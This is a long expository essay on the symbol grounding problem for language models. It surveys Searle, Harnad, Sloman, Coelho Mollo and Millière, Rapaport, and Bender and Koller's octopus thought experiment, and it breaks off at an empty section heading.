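# How a language model's concepts can be grounded through embodiment, interaction and internal reflection

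## What it takes for a symbol to stand for something

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols inside a system could stand for things in the world without someone outside it to interpret them. It took its modern form in arguments about the artificial intelligence of the 1970s and 1980s, when programs stored facts as strings of symbols and reasoned by rearranging the strings. Large language models have revived the problem because they mostly learn from text and answer in text. A model can write a sensible paragraph about rainstorms, but people who know these systems well disagree about whether anything inside the model is about rain.

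### Formal symbols and what they lack

A formal symbol is a shape that a system manipulates by rules that depend only on shape. For example, to apply the rule "from any string of the form A & B, write down A" to "it is raining & the shop is shut", a clerk finds the "&" and copies what stands to its left. Knowing about rain would not help. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad set out eight conditions for a symbol system. Roughly, the tokens are arbitrary physical marks; explicit rules, themselves strings of tokens, combine them by shape alone; simple tokens build up into longer strings; and the whole system can be interpreted systematically, so that its strings can be read as describing states of affairs. A thermostat does not meet these conditions because, although one can describe it as obeying the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", that rule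 is not written out anywhere inside it.

The problem starts with the final condition, which requires only that somebody could read the strings as being about something, even if nothing in the system does.

John Searle (1980) had already illustrated this gap with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing that he cannot read and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out when certain other shapes come in. The people outside call what they send in "questions" and what they get back "answers", and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle has done everything a computer running the program would do, but he has learned only which shapes follow which. He concludes that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

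The obvious reply is that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese, even though the man, who is only a part of it, does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still know no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts a counter-example that may undermine this answer. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and thought only in Chinese. The neurons' ignorance of English would not show that Cole knew none.

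In Harnad's own example, you have to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more characters, and you never learn what any of them is about. Harnad called this a merry-go-round. The task is very hard if you already speak a language, but perhaps not hopeless. Cryptologists have done something close to it with ancient languages and secret codes, because they could draw on a first language and their experience of the world. In Harnad's second version, the learner has no first language. He thinks that task is impossible, and this is the version he compares to the position of a purely symbolic program. His remedy was to tie the elementary symbols to the senses.

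The dictionary example relies on intuition, and a dictionary is a poor model of the text a language model learns from. A dictionary contains definitions, while a training corpus also contains reports, quarrels, recipes and measurements. Much of the dispute about language models is over whether this extra material gives the learner something different in kind or only more of the same.

Both examples depend on the difference between derived meaning and meaning that a system has by itself. The ink in a book about Paris is about Paris because people wrote it and read it that way. Searle makes a similar point about tools. When people say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature, they extend their own intentionality (the philosophers' word for aboutness) to it. Derived meaning is still meaning, but it cannot explain how meaning began, and what the words are about makes no difference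 to the book itself.

Harnad calls the other kind of meaning "intrinsic", which can mislead. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use the word for meaning that does not depend on an interpreter, though it may still depend on relations between the system and its surroundings. Words that ants happen to trace in the sand have no meaning of this kind. We can explain what a photocopied letter means by pointing to the person who wrote the original and meant something by it. That explanation is not enough for most of a language model's sentences, because they are new and no particular author ever thought or wrote them.

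### From text to vectors

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections carry adjustable numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account of how it works. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers (an "embedding"), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer a mechanism known as attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, in proportion to how relevant they are. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can in this way pick up something from "class" rather than from "student". The vectors become more specific to their context as they go, and at the end the model computes a probability for every token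 that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In pre-training, a language model predicts each next token in a corpus that often contains trillions of words. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors, so "coffee" lies close to "tea". Predictions are scored against the text, not against the world. If a pamphlet in the corpus contains the sentence "the Earth is flat", then "flat" counts as the correct prediction there, even though the sentence is false.

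In post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations, and then on answers that people have ranked, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. Some of this training rewards factual accuracy, so a true answer can score higher than one that is merely likely. Facts about the world therefore help determine which internal states the training keeps. The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) makes this kind of selection history one of its two conditions for grounding.

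A language model's vectors differ somewhat from the symbols that Searle and Harnad had in mind. The position of the vector for "dog" reflects how people use the word, whereas the word's shape is arbitrary. Harnad argued that neural networks are not symbol systems because their patterns of connection do not combine according to a formal syntax. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless hold that vectors face the same difficulty as symbols, which they call the "vector grounding problem". A model trained on text relates vectors to other vectors by algebra, and it is unclear how any of them comes to be about a dog.

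Researchers can at least examine a model's internal activity. For example, they can test whether a model keeps track of a subject's grammatical number, which would help it continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". They feed the model many sentences, record its activations (the values its units take at some layer), and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell singular from plural subjects using only those values. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the activations contain information about number. The model may not use that information, since a network can carry information that plays no part in its output.

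Researchers can test whether a model uses information about number by erasing it from the activations, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the model then gets verbs wrong. In work that Millière and Buckner cite, it did. Now suppose the model makes an error without this intervention, putting a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe classifies the activations as "plural". If pushing the activations back towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is fair evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject.

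But saying that something was "misrepresented" assumes a standard of correctness, and Millière and Buckner are clear that neither the probe nor the intervention supplies one. Such a standard requires a theory of what a state has the function of tracking. Grammatical number is also a fact about language, so a state could track it perfectly without being about anything outside text.

Much of the philosophical argument concerns text-only systems, which are trained on text and, in use, have contact with the world only through the text they exchange with users. Many current models also take images, call tools such as a search engine, run code, and sometimes keep an external memory. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training data include camera images, the robot's own bodily states and records of its movements.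 A search engine mostly returns more text, while a camera provides non-text input, and training on action can tie internal states to whether the action worked. Text-only systems remain the useful test case because any grounding they have must have come through words.

### Five senses of grounding

Part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which different fields use for different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière sort out five senses.

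- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both hook onto the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sensory and motor representations in the same system. For "football" these might be the look of a pitch, the movement of kicking and the sound of a struck ball.
- Relational grounding connects words to other words, as when somebody learns that bachelors are unmarried males.
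- Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to establish common ground, which is what they take themselves to share and build on. One says "the bank", the other asks whether that means the river or the building, and they carry on from the answer.
- Epistemic grounding connects language to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, searched a base of facts and rules about blood infections to suggest a diagnosis.

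They argue that only referential grounding escapes Harnad's merry-go-round, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols. Linking a word to a mental image of a football doesn't explain what makes the image represent footballs. Linking it to a knowledge base only adds more representations, which raise the same question. Two speakers who negotiate a shared meaning must already have meanings to negotiate with. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist only of the inferences these words permit.

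This classification seems right, but it leaves open whether eyes, hands or conversation contribute to grounding. A camera is causally related to whatever is in front of it, and that relation could well be part of what makes an internal state refer. The argument requires only that the link to the thing itself is what makes the state refer. It is simplest, then, to use "grounding" on its own for whatever makes a symbol stand for something independently of an outside interpreter, and to ask how a system might acquire it.

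### Three routes to the world

A system's first grounded symbols may be ones that refer to parts of the system itself. For example, a program can store a number in a memory cell and keep the cell's address, say 4096. The address refers to the cell because the machine uses it to find the cell and read or overwrite its contents, whether or not anyone interprets it that way. In internal reflection, symbols denote the system's own states and operations because the system can inspect them and act on them. A sceptic will say that the meaning belongs to the engineers because they built the addressing scheme. This is a fair worry, but the link doesn't obviously depend on the engineers continuing to interpret it just because they built it.

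Sensorimotor coupling connects a robot's internal states to objects in the world. When a robot has a cup in view, an internal state becomes active and steers the gripper towards the handle. The state is connected to cups both by what activates it and by what the robot does next. If a photograph of a cup activates the same state, the gripper closes on air, and the robot could learn from that mistake. This is more than sensorimotor grounding in the sense just listed, since the cup itself is part of the loop.

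Linguistic interaction is one way a symbol can come to stand for something: people learn what it refers to through other speakers' texts, replies or corrections. For example, the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano died in 1932, but people can still use his name to refer to him because it was passed down through books and teachers from people who had met him. A text-only system clearly depends most on this route.

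The routes can combine. A child usually learns the word "cup" while handling cups, with a parent there to correct them if they call a bowl a cup.

### Reference, concepts, understanding, consciousness

A pupil who knows only that Peano was a mathematician can still ask when Peano died, and the question is about Peano, so the pupil's word refers to him. But if a concept is a capacity to sort, infer and act with respect to some kind of thing, the pupil's concept of Peano is very thin. Whether a word refers and whether the system using it has a good concept are therefore different questions, and a language model could do well on one and badly on the other.

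A third question is whether a system understands what it says, which Searle meant his Chinese room argument to answer, and a fourth is whether it is conscious. Here too, a system may have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who rejects Searle's link between the two might hold that a program could produce understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could have a dog's level of consciousness without understanding any human language.

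Coelho Mollo and Millière state that a system's internal states can have content without the system having a mind, understanding or consciousness. One of their examples from neuroscience makes this plausible. Cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle makes them respond where there is no edge. It is natural to say that the cells then wrongly represent an edge, but nobody supposes that a cell understands what an edge is.

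Searle would object to this division. His later accounts tie meaning closely to consciousness, and if he is right, we cannot determine whether a machine's words refer without first determining whether it has a conscious mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his 1980 argument does not directly support the step from understanding to consciousness. The discussion below addresses the first two questions, reference and concepts, where there is evidence to examine even without a theory of consciousness. Researchers can trace how a system came to use a word and what its internal states respond to, and they can test what it can sort and infer.

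## The view that meaning begins inside the machine

The philosopher Aaron Sloman argued in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) that the first things a machine's symbols can stand for are parts of the machine itself. This was partly an answer to Searle, and Sloman built the rest of his account of meaning on it. He agreed with Searle that good behaviour is not enough for understanding. A programmer with extraordinary foresight could guess every question a tester would ask and store the answers in a huge table. The machine would pass the test, but nobody could rely on it to answer a question the programmer had not foreseen. Sloman therefore asked what in a machine's workings could connect a symbol to a thing.

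### The semantic linkage problem

To use a name for something, you seem to need some other way of relating to it, such as seeing or remembering it. Sloman calls this the "semantic linkage" problem. The story-understanding programs of the time translated English into an internal notation, but this didn't solve the problem, because something still had to connect the notation to the parties and murders in the stories. Harnad later described the same difficulty with his merry-go-round.

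A direct causal link to the object can't explain reference in general, since people refer to the long dead and to things that never existed. But Sloman saw that reference is fairly easy to explain when the object is part of the machine, such as a location in its memory, an action it can perform or a pattern it can test for. The link may then be a simple causal relation. He conjectured that more sophisticated kinds of reference must build on this internal kind.

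He also thought that creatures use symbols internally before they converse, both in evolution and in each individual's learning. A creature has to store information and make plans before it can use a public language, and using that language also takes internal computation. If he is right, meaning could not have begun with a community of speakers, though a community can enrich it.

### Addresses, instructions, tests and numbers

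Sloman's basic definition of reference for a simple computer is causal. A symbol refers to an object, for a given machine, when the symbol makes the machine's activities "relate to or involve" that object. A memory address refers to a particular cell because it directs the machine to that cell, and an instruction denotes an action because it makes the machine perform that action. Sloman regards this imperative kind of meaning as basic in computers, where even an expression that denotes something, such as "3 + 4", is often an instruction to compute a value.

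Tests give the machine symbols for properties and relations. For example, a symbol for equality makes the machine compare two patterns and produce one of two results. Such tests lead to something like a statement. On Sloman's account, S means for U that P is the case if, in certain contexts, S causes U to do certain things only when P is the case.

Numbers need different treatment because they have no place in memory. Sloman proposes that a symbol refers to a number when it belongs to a class of symbols that the machine manipulates in the ways characteristic of counting and adding. He compares this to a young child's grasp of number words, which at its core is a memorised sequence used in counting. This definition depends on how the symbols are used, and it is no longer causal in the original sense because nothing can read or overwrite the number seven.

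### A program that can be wrong about its memory

Consider a program with four steps:

1. Write 7 in cell 4096.
2. Copy the contents of cell 4096 into cell 5000.
3. Do some other work.
4. If cell 5000 contains 7, run job A; otherwise run job B.

In the first step, "4096" denotes a certain cell because executing the instruction makes the machine write there. If the manual misprints the address as 4069, engineers who read it will think of the wrong cell, but the machine will still write to the right one. If the engineers then decide that the number in the cell represents the number of chairs in a hall, that part of its meaning is derived, because nothing in these steps connects the number with chairs.

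The words "for U" in the definition also matter because the same address, "4096", can refer to different physical cells for two programs on one computer. A modern operating system usually gives each running program its own set of addresses and translates them into physical locations. Sloman allows for this by including locations in "virtual machines", machines that exist as patterns of activity in other machines.

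Cell 5000 holds a saved copy, which programmers call a cache. Suppose that during the third step another part of the program changes cell 4096 to 9 and leaves the copy alone. The program then runs job A as if cell 4096 still held 7, and we would naturally say that the program is wrong about what the cell contains. The 7 in cell 5000 can be wrong only because the program uses it as a record of cell 4096, having taken the value from there and consulting it instead of looking again. The case is stronger if the program also compares the two cells and copies the value again when they differ, because the ability to find and correct errors in stored symbols is one of Sloman's conditions for using a language.

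The address itself is harder to get wrong. Suppose a hardware fault makes every instruction containing "4096" write to cell 4097. On the causal definition, "4096" now seems to refer to cell 4097, so the machine has made no mistake. Most people would prefer to say that it missed its target. That judgment depends on what the address is supposed to do because of its design or history, neither of which is in the definition. The definition also doesn't explain why "4096" refers to the cell and not to the wires that carry the signal, which the machine's activity also involves.

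Sloman himself found a related gap. A component that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 stands for "true". If 1 stands for "false", the same component computes "or", because it outputs "false" only when both inputs are false. The formal operations fit both readings equally well, even if the manual specifies one of them.

Sloman suggests that a machine could distinguish "true" from "false" by checking its stored statements and associating "true" with those that pass. The difference is deeper if the machine has its own motives, because true beliefs are generally the ones that let it satisfy its desires by planning. Sloman admits that neither connection is simple. A check may contain errors, and a true belief combined with a false one can lead to a disastrous plan. The appeal to motives also complicates his conjecture. Many of the desires he has in mind would be for things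 outside the machine, so even the meaning of "true" inside it may depend partly on success in the world.

### Descriptions connected to what they describe

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith extended this kind of link from single cells to a whole running program. He wanted a program to have a description of itself that was causally connected to it, so that changes in either one would carry over to the other. A user manual lacks this connection, because writing in the manual doesn't change the program. Smith called his approach procedural reflection and designed a version of the programming language Lisp, 3-Lisp, to provide it. A 3-Lisp program can obtain, as ordinary data, the expression it is evaluating, the current values of its variables and a representation of what it will do next. It can change these and continue from the changed version.

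This is an unusually clear case of internal reflection, and it shows what a language model might lack. A model can repeat the many accurate descriptions of language models in its training corpus. But unless something in its own processing connects such a description to the states it describes, the model is only reciting what it has learnt. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's reports about its own states have such a connection.

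In *Consciousness as Self-Function* (1997), the computer scientist Donald Perlis asks how a system could come to treat one of its own symbols as merely a symbol. Changing the words "this is a dog" to "this is a wolf" doesn't change the dog. Suppose you conclude that John is old because he has grey hair, then learn that he is 25 and went grey early. You can now recognize "John is old" as a belief you used to hold and compare it with what is true of John. Perlis argues that to correct errors like this, a system must represent the thing, its own symbol for the thing, and the relation between them. The program that compares cells 4096 and 5000 does a crude version of this, with the advantage that it can read the cell directly, while you could only find out about John by getting more evidence.

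Perlis also warns that a sentence can seem to refer to itself when its readers do all the referring. "This sentence has five words" expresses nothing without people to interpret it. He imagines a robot, Ralph, with the sentence "Ralph is American" in its knowledge base. That sentence alone does not make Ralph refer to himself, and adding "I am Ralph" only gives him another sentence. It helps to link "I" to Ralph's body, so that he can order a new arm when his own breaks. But this is not enough, because he could do the same for another robot, Sue, if he knew which factory built her.

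Perlis thinks Ralph needs a stronger kind of self-reference if the new arm must arrive within 24 hours, because Ralph then has to limit the time he spends deciding how to order it. A second process could watch the clock, but watching takes time too, so a third process would have to watch the second, and so on. To escape this regress, Perlis argues, Ralph must treat all the reasoning as his own, including the reasoning he is doing at that moment. Perlis calls this "strong self-reference" and concedes that he has no precise account of it. He also identifies it with consciousness, which is a much larger claim. The deadline argument seems too quick to establish even that Ralph needs strong self-reference, because an ordinary timer could interrupt all of his deliberation after an hour without representing any of it.

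### From memory cells to the Tower of London

Sloman describes the world of a machine's internal states, numbers and symbol patterns as "completely accessible" to it, a phrase he borrows from the computer scientist William Woods. The machine can inspect any of its memory cells or count the items in a list. But it has only partial evidence about the outside world, and can never completely verify or refute a statement about that world.

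Sloman's first step outwards is to let a set of axioms partly define new symbols. For example, the axiom that any two points lie on exactly one line limits what "point" and "line" could mean, but not by much. It is still true if the "points" are Ann, Bob and Cat and the "lines" are the three possible pairs of them. Adding the rest of Euclid's axioms rules out this interpretation, but others remain. Sloman thinks people born blind can give colour words much of their meaning in a similar way, by connecting them with "surface", "edge", "stripe" and other words they share with sighted people.

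Perception and action narrow the possibilities further. A vision program may contain data structures and procedures instead of axioms. If it also uses the structures to guide actions and predict their results, the loop of prediction, action and feedback would work only in some environments. Those environments correspond to the interpretations that make a set of axioms true. Sloman does not claim that only one possibility will remain. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman had raised a more severe objection to theories that rely on structure alone, arguing that structure rules out almost nothing.

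Sloman therefore uses causal links to explain how a thought can be about a particular thing. A thinker with no causal connection to our world could still have the thought that somewhere there is an old fortress beside a river. But nothing would make this a thought about the Tower of London if some other fortress fitted the description equally well. The same goes for the physical properties found in our world, such as magnetism. Sloman thinks that causal links reduce this ambiguity but never completely remove it, and that they need not run through the thinker's own senses.

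Sloman illustrates the last point with two machines. One runs a program, P1, and has television cameras, mechanical arms and a terminal. The other runs P2 and has only the terminal. P2 contains all of P1 except the parts needed for interacting with the cameras and arms. Both machines can learn about the world from somebody who types at the terminal. Sloman says that P2 can think about the same world as P1, much as a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen is able to think about the same world as other people. Palaeontologists, who have never seen a living dinosaur, are in a similar position. The person at the terminal, like a fossil, provides a causal link to the world, though an indirect and usually limited one.

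This is probably the most useful part of the paper for anyone thinking about text-only systems, but it is easy to read too much into the case. P2 starts with nearly everything in P1, including structures rich enough to support seeing and handling things, though it lacks the equipment to do either. A language model starts with random weights and has to build its structures from text. Sloman's argument gives no reason to think that text is enough to build structures as rich as P2's. But his requirement concerns what the internal structures can support, not where they came from, so if training on text did produce such structures, the argument would apply to the model too.

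Sloman expected even a well-equipped thinker to touch reality only "at relatively scattered points". Our concepts of an atom, Julius Caesar and the inside of the sun go well beyond anything we perceive. In later slides, *Getting meaning off the ground* (2002), he contrasted symbol grounding with "symbol tethering". Tethering suits his view better because a few ropes can hold a large structure in place without touching most of its parts.

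Drew McDermott, another computer scientist, put less weight on connections inside the machine. His statement for a 1983 panel with Sloman, *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols?*, describes a robot in the path of a car. The robot's sensors put the expression (CAR-COMING) into its formal system. The system infers (SHOULD-DO (JUMP)) and sends (JUMP) to the motors, and the robot jumps. McDermott thinks the symbols refer because there is an interpretation under which the sensors usually produce true expressions, the inferences tend to lead from truths to truths, and the motors tend to carry out the actions that the expressions they receive stand for. If somebody instead interpreted (CAR-COMING) as "rice pudding present", the sensors would mostly produce false expressions.

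On this account, the interpretation helps explain why the robot succeeds but has no effect on what happens inside it. This seems wrong about memory addresses, because the cell is part of the machine and using the symbol leads the machine to it. McDermott and Sloman are fairly close about cars, though, since both ask which interpretation fits the whole loop from sensing to acting. Under McDermott's conditions, P2 would also depend on people usually typing true sentences at the terminal, because that is its only "sensor".

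### Whether symbol manipulation is enough

The philosopher William Rapaport makes the bolder claim, in "Semantics as Syntax" (*APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers*, 2017), that suitable symbol manipulation is enough for a system to understand natural language. By "syntax" he means any properties of a set of items and the relations among them, which covers far more than grammar. Semantics relates two such sets, such as words and the things that give them their meaning.

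Rapaport then combines the two sets into one. A relation between words and something outside them becomes a relation between members of the same set, which he defines as syntax. He says that some of a person's neurons fire for the word "hamburger" and others fire to represent the hamburger the person sees. Both patterns belong to one system, and the brain can relate them to each other. A computer could also represent the hamburger internally, using sensors.

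Rapaport accepts that explaining one set of symbols in terms of another has to stop somewhere, and he thinks we understand the last set by getting used to it. As an example, he introduces a notation with strings such as F3(A1, A1) and rules for deriving some strings from others. He later reveals that it is ordinary propositional logic, with F3 standing for "if ... then". He believes that a reader who kept manipulating the strings would have come to understand them even without being told.

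Searle objected that the internal hamburger is only more symbols. Rapaport agrees, but replies that this is how semantics works. His view has some appeal as an account of understanding, since a person's understanding may be nothing more than the ability to relate words to images, draw conclusions and answer new questions. But it leaves reference unexplained because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, connecting a word to an image does not settle what the image is of. In Rapaport's example, the internal representative exists because somebody saw a hamburger. That causal history, which is not a relation among the symbols, helps determine what the representative refers to.

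### The charge that every computer uses meanings

One objection to Sloman's definition is that it is far too broad. If a memory address refers to a cell because it directs the machine there, a pocket calculator uses meaningful symbols. Even a thermostat might qualify, since a bent metal strip makes it turn on the furnace.

Sloman thinks that the simplest computers attach meanings "of a primitive sort" to their symbols and that filing cabinets and photocopiers do not. But he denies that this gives computers understanding in the full human sense, because he thinks the word "understanding" covers a cluster of capacities, and different people, animals and machines have different parts of it. Besides referring to its own parts, a system may be able to build complex symbols from simple ones, examine its symbols as objects, draw inferences, correct errors, extend its language or form goals. A thermostat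 has almost none of these capacities, an ordinary computer has more, and a planning program has more still. Sloman thinks there is no precise answer to which of them real understanding requires, because the ordinary word has no precise boundary.

Sloman takes especially seriously people's capacity to care about what they understand. To care about information in this way, a machine would need its own preferences and some way of generating and comparing motives. Without these, it might understand well enough to be a completely obedient servant, but Sloman would not trust it to run a large company or look after children.

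The cluster reply works against someone who demands a yes or no about understanding, but it works less well for reference, where the question can be quite definite. If a machine uses "cup", we want to know whether the word stands for cups, and listing the machine's other abilities may not settle that. The reply also leaves open how much of the cluster depends on the internal reference Sloman begins with.

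This last difficulty arises for a language model because it isn't obvious which system should count as U. One candidate is the computer that runs the model. It uses addresses to fetch the model's weights, and on Sloman's definition those addresses refer to memory cells. But they would work just as well if the weights were random, so they contribute nothing to what the model's word "cup" stands for. The network itself is a better candidate. In the sentence about the student and the easy class, attention can link "it" to "class". By the causal definition, the part of the vector for "it" that creates this link refers to an item in the text. This is a plausible case of internal reference, and the model very likely needs many such links to use words well. But they lead only to other parts of the text or the network, so they can't explain why "cup" would be about cups.

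## The view that meaning needs perception and action

The most obvious way to connect a word like "cup" to cups is through what a system can do when one is in front of it. Harnad based his 1990 solution to the symbol grounding problem on this idea, and has since defended a stronger version against claims that language models understand what they write. In his view, a system's words mean something to it only if it can use its own senses and movements to identify and interact with enough of the things they name.

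### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad distinguishes two human abilities, using horses as an example. People discriminate when they tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, and they identify when they call an animal a horse rather than a mule or a donkey. He thinks these abilities need different internal mechanisms.

A system needs iconic representations to discriminate between objects. These icons are analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. The system compares two horses by laying one icon over the other and registering how much they differ, without needing an observer inside the head to look at them.

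Icons are no use for identification because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A horse seen from behind may look more like a mule seen from behind than like a horse seen from the side. The system therefore needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse with them. Some feature detectors may be innate, but evolution could not provide them for every category, so the system has to learn most of them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this by receiving icons together with feedback about their names, and adjusting the weight of each feature until it got the names right.

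The symbol "horse" is the name the system gives to this category, but Harnad does not think that it means anything yet. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a system that can only produce "horse" in front of horses has "an inert taxonomy". Meaning comes in when the system can combine names into descriptions:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Suppose a girl has learned to tell horses from donkeys and mules, and stripes from spots and checks. She has never seen a zebra, but somebody tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes. At the zoo, she can rule out a tiger, which has stripes but isn't a horse, and a brown pony, which is a horse without stripes. She can name the first zebra she sees because it fits both categories. Her word "zebra" is connected to zebras through "horse" and "stripes", and she can use it to learn further words. She would mistake a horse painted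 with stripes for a zebra, but Harnad's learner only needs features good enough to resolve the confusions it has met so far, and can add more later.

A conventional program could store the same string, but there "horse" leads only to other strings, so you could reinterpret them all as being about fish and nothing would go wrong. If you reinterpreted the girl's words this way, you would soon find her applying "horse" to the wrong animals. Harnad says what a system can do with the things its symbols refer to "fixes" the interpretation.

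Harnad thinks most of the work in grounding symbols is picking out the things they refer to, so people who plan to build the symbol system first and attach a camera afterwards underestimate the problem. If somebody had connected every entry in a Chinese dictionary to the right things in the world, we would hardly need the definitions.

### Why talk is not enough

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people who converse with it in writing can tell it from a person. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, a long dialogue with ChatGPT, calls this verbal test T2. A robot passes his T3 test if it can also do what people do with the things they talk about. In the journal version, *Language writ large*, Harnad says a machine would have to keep up the performance for a lifetime to pass either test. A twenty-minute contest with ten judges would not count.

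Searle's Chinese room argument is one reason for preferring T3. Searle could run any purely verbal program himself and still not understand Chinese, but seeing and grasping involve more than computation. He could do the calculations that guide a robot's arm without lifting a cup, so running the robot's program would not make him the whole system, as running a chatbot's would. In 1980 Searle had imagined a version of the room in which, unknown to him, some of the incoming symbols came from a camera and some of those he handed out drove motors. He thought he would still understand nothing. On Harnad's view, the man in the room would then be doing only part of what the robot does, so his failure to understand is poor evidence about whether the robot understands.

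Harnad thinks the robot must act as well as see because to categorise is to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, and naming comes later. He imagines somebody marooned alone on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The castaway tries one, falls ill or doesn't, and gradually learns which colours, textures and smells to avoid. Animals and infants learn this way without words. A companion who knew the island could tell the castaway which features to look for, but only if the castaway already knew what the words for those features referred to.

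This is a good argument that a learner needs consequences, because the illness makes the classification a bad one. It is a weaker argument that the learner needs limbs, since naming can also be right or wrong, and Harnad's 1990 network learned from feedback about names. His behavioural test at that time required only that a system could discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. In a more recent post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad calls the motor side critical and says that receiving input from things and naming them is not enough. The best reason for the change may be that a poisonous mushroom makes you ill whatever anybody calls it, whereas a name is right only because speakers use it that way.

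Harnad does not think grounding depends on any particular sense. Helen Keller was blind and deaf, but she could touch, smell and handle things, and he thinks this was enough to ground her first words. She could then learn the rest through language. He also says the "experience" needed for grounding only has to take place, so the robot need not feel anything. But he thinks understanding does involve feeling, so a T3 robot might have grounded words and still not understand them.

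### How many words need a direct link

The zebra example suggests that a learner could get most words from definitions. To find out how many must come from elsewhere, you can treat a dictionary as a directed graph. Each content word (a noun, verb or adjective) is a point, and an arrow runs from each word to every word it helps to define. Function words such as "not" and "if" stay out of the graph because they have uses but no referents. Here is a dictionary of eight words:

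| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| big | not small | small |
| small | not big | big |
| stripe | a big line | big, line |
| line | a small stripe | small, stripe |
| horse | a big animal | big, animal |
| animal | a horse or the like | horse |
| pony | a small horse | small, horse |
| zebra | a horse with stripes | horse, stripe |

If you know none of these words, the definitions cannot teach you any of them. The definitions of "big" and "small" each use the other word, as do those of "stripe" and "line", and of "horse" and "animal". You have to learn at least one word from each pair in some other way, and three words are enough. Once you know "big", "stripe" and "horse" from examples, you can work out "small" and "animal", then "line", "pony" and "zebra". You could also start with "small", "line" and "animal". With two choices for each pair, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8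 smallest sets of starting words.

Mathematicians call this the minimum feedback vertex set problem. A minimal grounding set, or MinSet, is a smallest set of words whose deletion from the graph leaves no loops. Without loops, if you know the words in a MinSet, you can always find an unlearned word whose defining words you already know, until you have learned them all. "Pony" and "zebra" aren't used to define any other word, so you can delete them at the start. If you keep deleting such words until none is left, you reach what researchers call the Kernel, which contains every MinSet and here consists of the other six words.

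Harnad summarises the results of *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2016), a study of real dictionaries that he co-wrote. The Kernel was about 10% of the dictionary and a MinSet had about 1,000 words, though each dictionary had many different MinSets. Words deeper in the structure tended to be more frequent, and children tended to learn them younger, but the correlation was mild.

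The research shows that a system could have a direct link for only a small part of its vocabulary and still reach the rest. It does not show that a child need only learn 1,000 words by pointing and handling. Lexicographers write dictionaries for adults, and Harnad himself thinks that children ground many more words directly than the minimum. Definitions are also approximate. For example, "a horse or the like" would not help you much with a snail. The graph does not show what form the direct link must take. Anything that fixed the referents of a MinSet without relying on definitions would break the circle, so the claim that only perception and action could do it needs a separate argument.

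### The octopus on the cable

Language models learn from much more than definitions. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave an argument that also applies to conversation. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

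The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can produce the sort of praise B used to give. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are and could not even pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Its earlier replies made sense only because A could interpret them.

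The octopus learns from real messages, which is much closer to pre-training than following rules somebody else has written, as Searle's clerk did. Bender and Koller also require more for meaning than Harnad does. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression e and a communicative intent i, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by using the expression. Somebody who says "It's cold in here" may want you to close the window, and you could know what "cold" refers to without realizing that. The octopus receives the expressions but never the intents, so it can learn from only one side of the relation.

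The prediction about the bear doesn't hold for current language models, which can give sensible advice about bears and improvised weapons. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a model's corpus contains plenty about both subjects. This difference could explain why the octopus failed, but then it failed for lack of data, and its failure is no longer evidence that text is the wrong kind of data. The coconut is the stronger example. However many messages the octopus reads, it has never had to pick out a coconut, and Harnad's argument depends on this same ability. He never claimed that success in conversation requires it. He says that models pass T2, but by "cheating", with a superhuman set of crib notes.

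### Why ungrounded words might work so well

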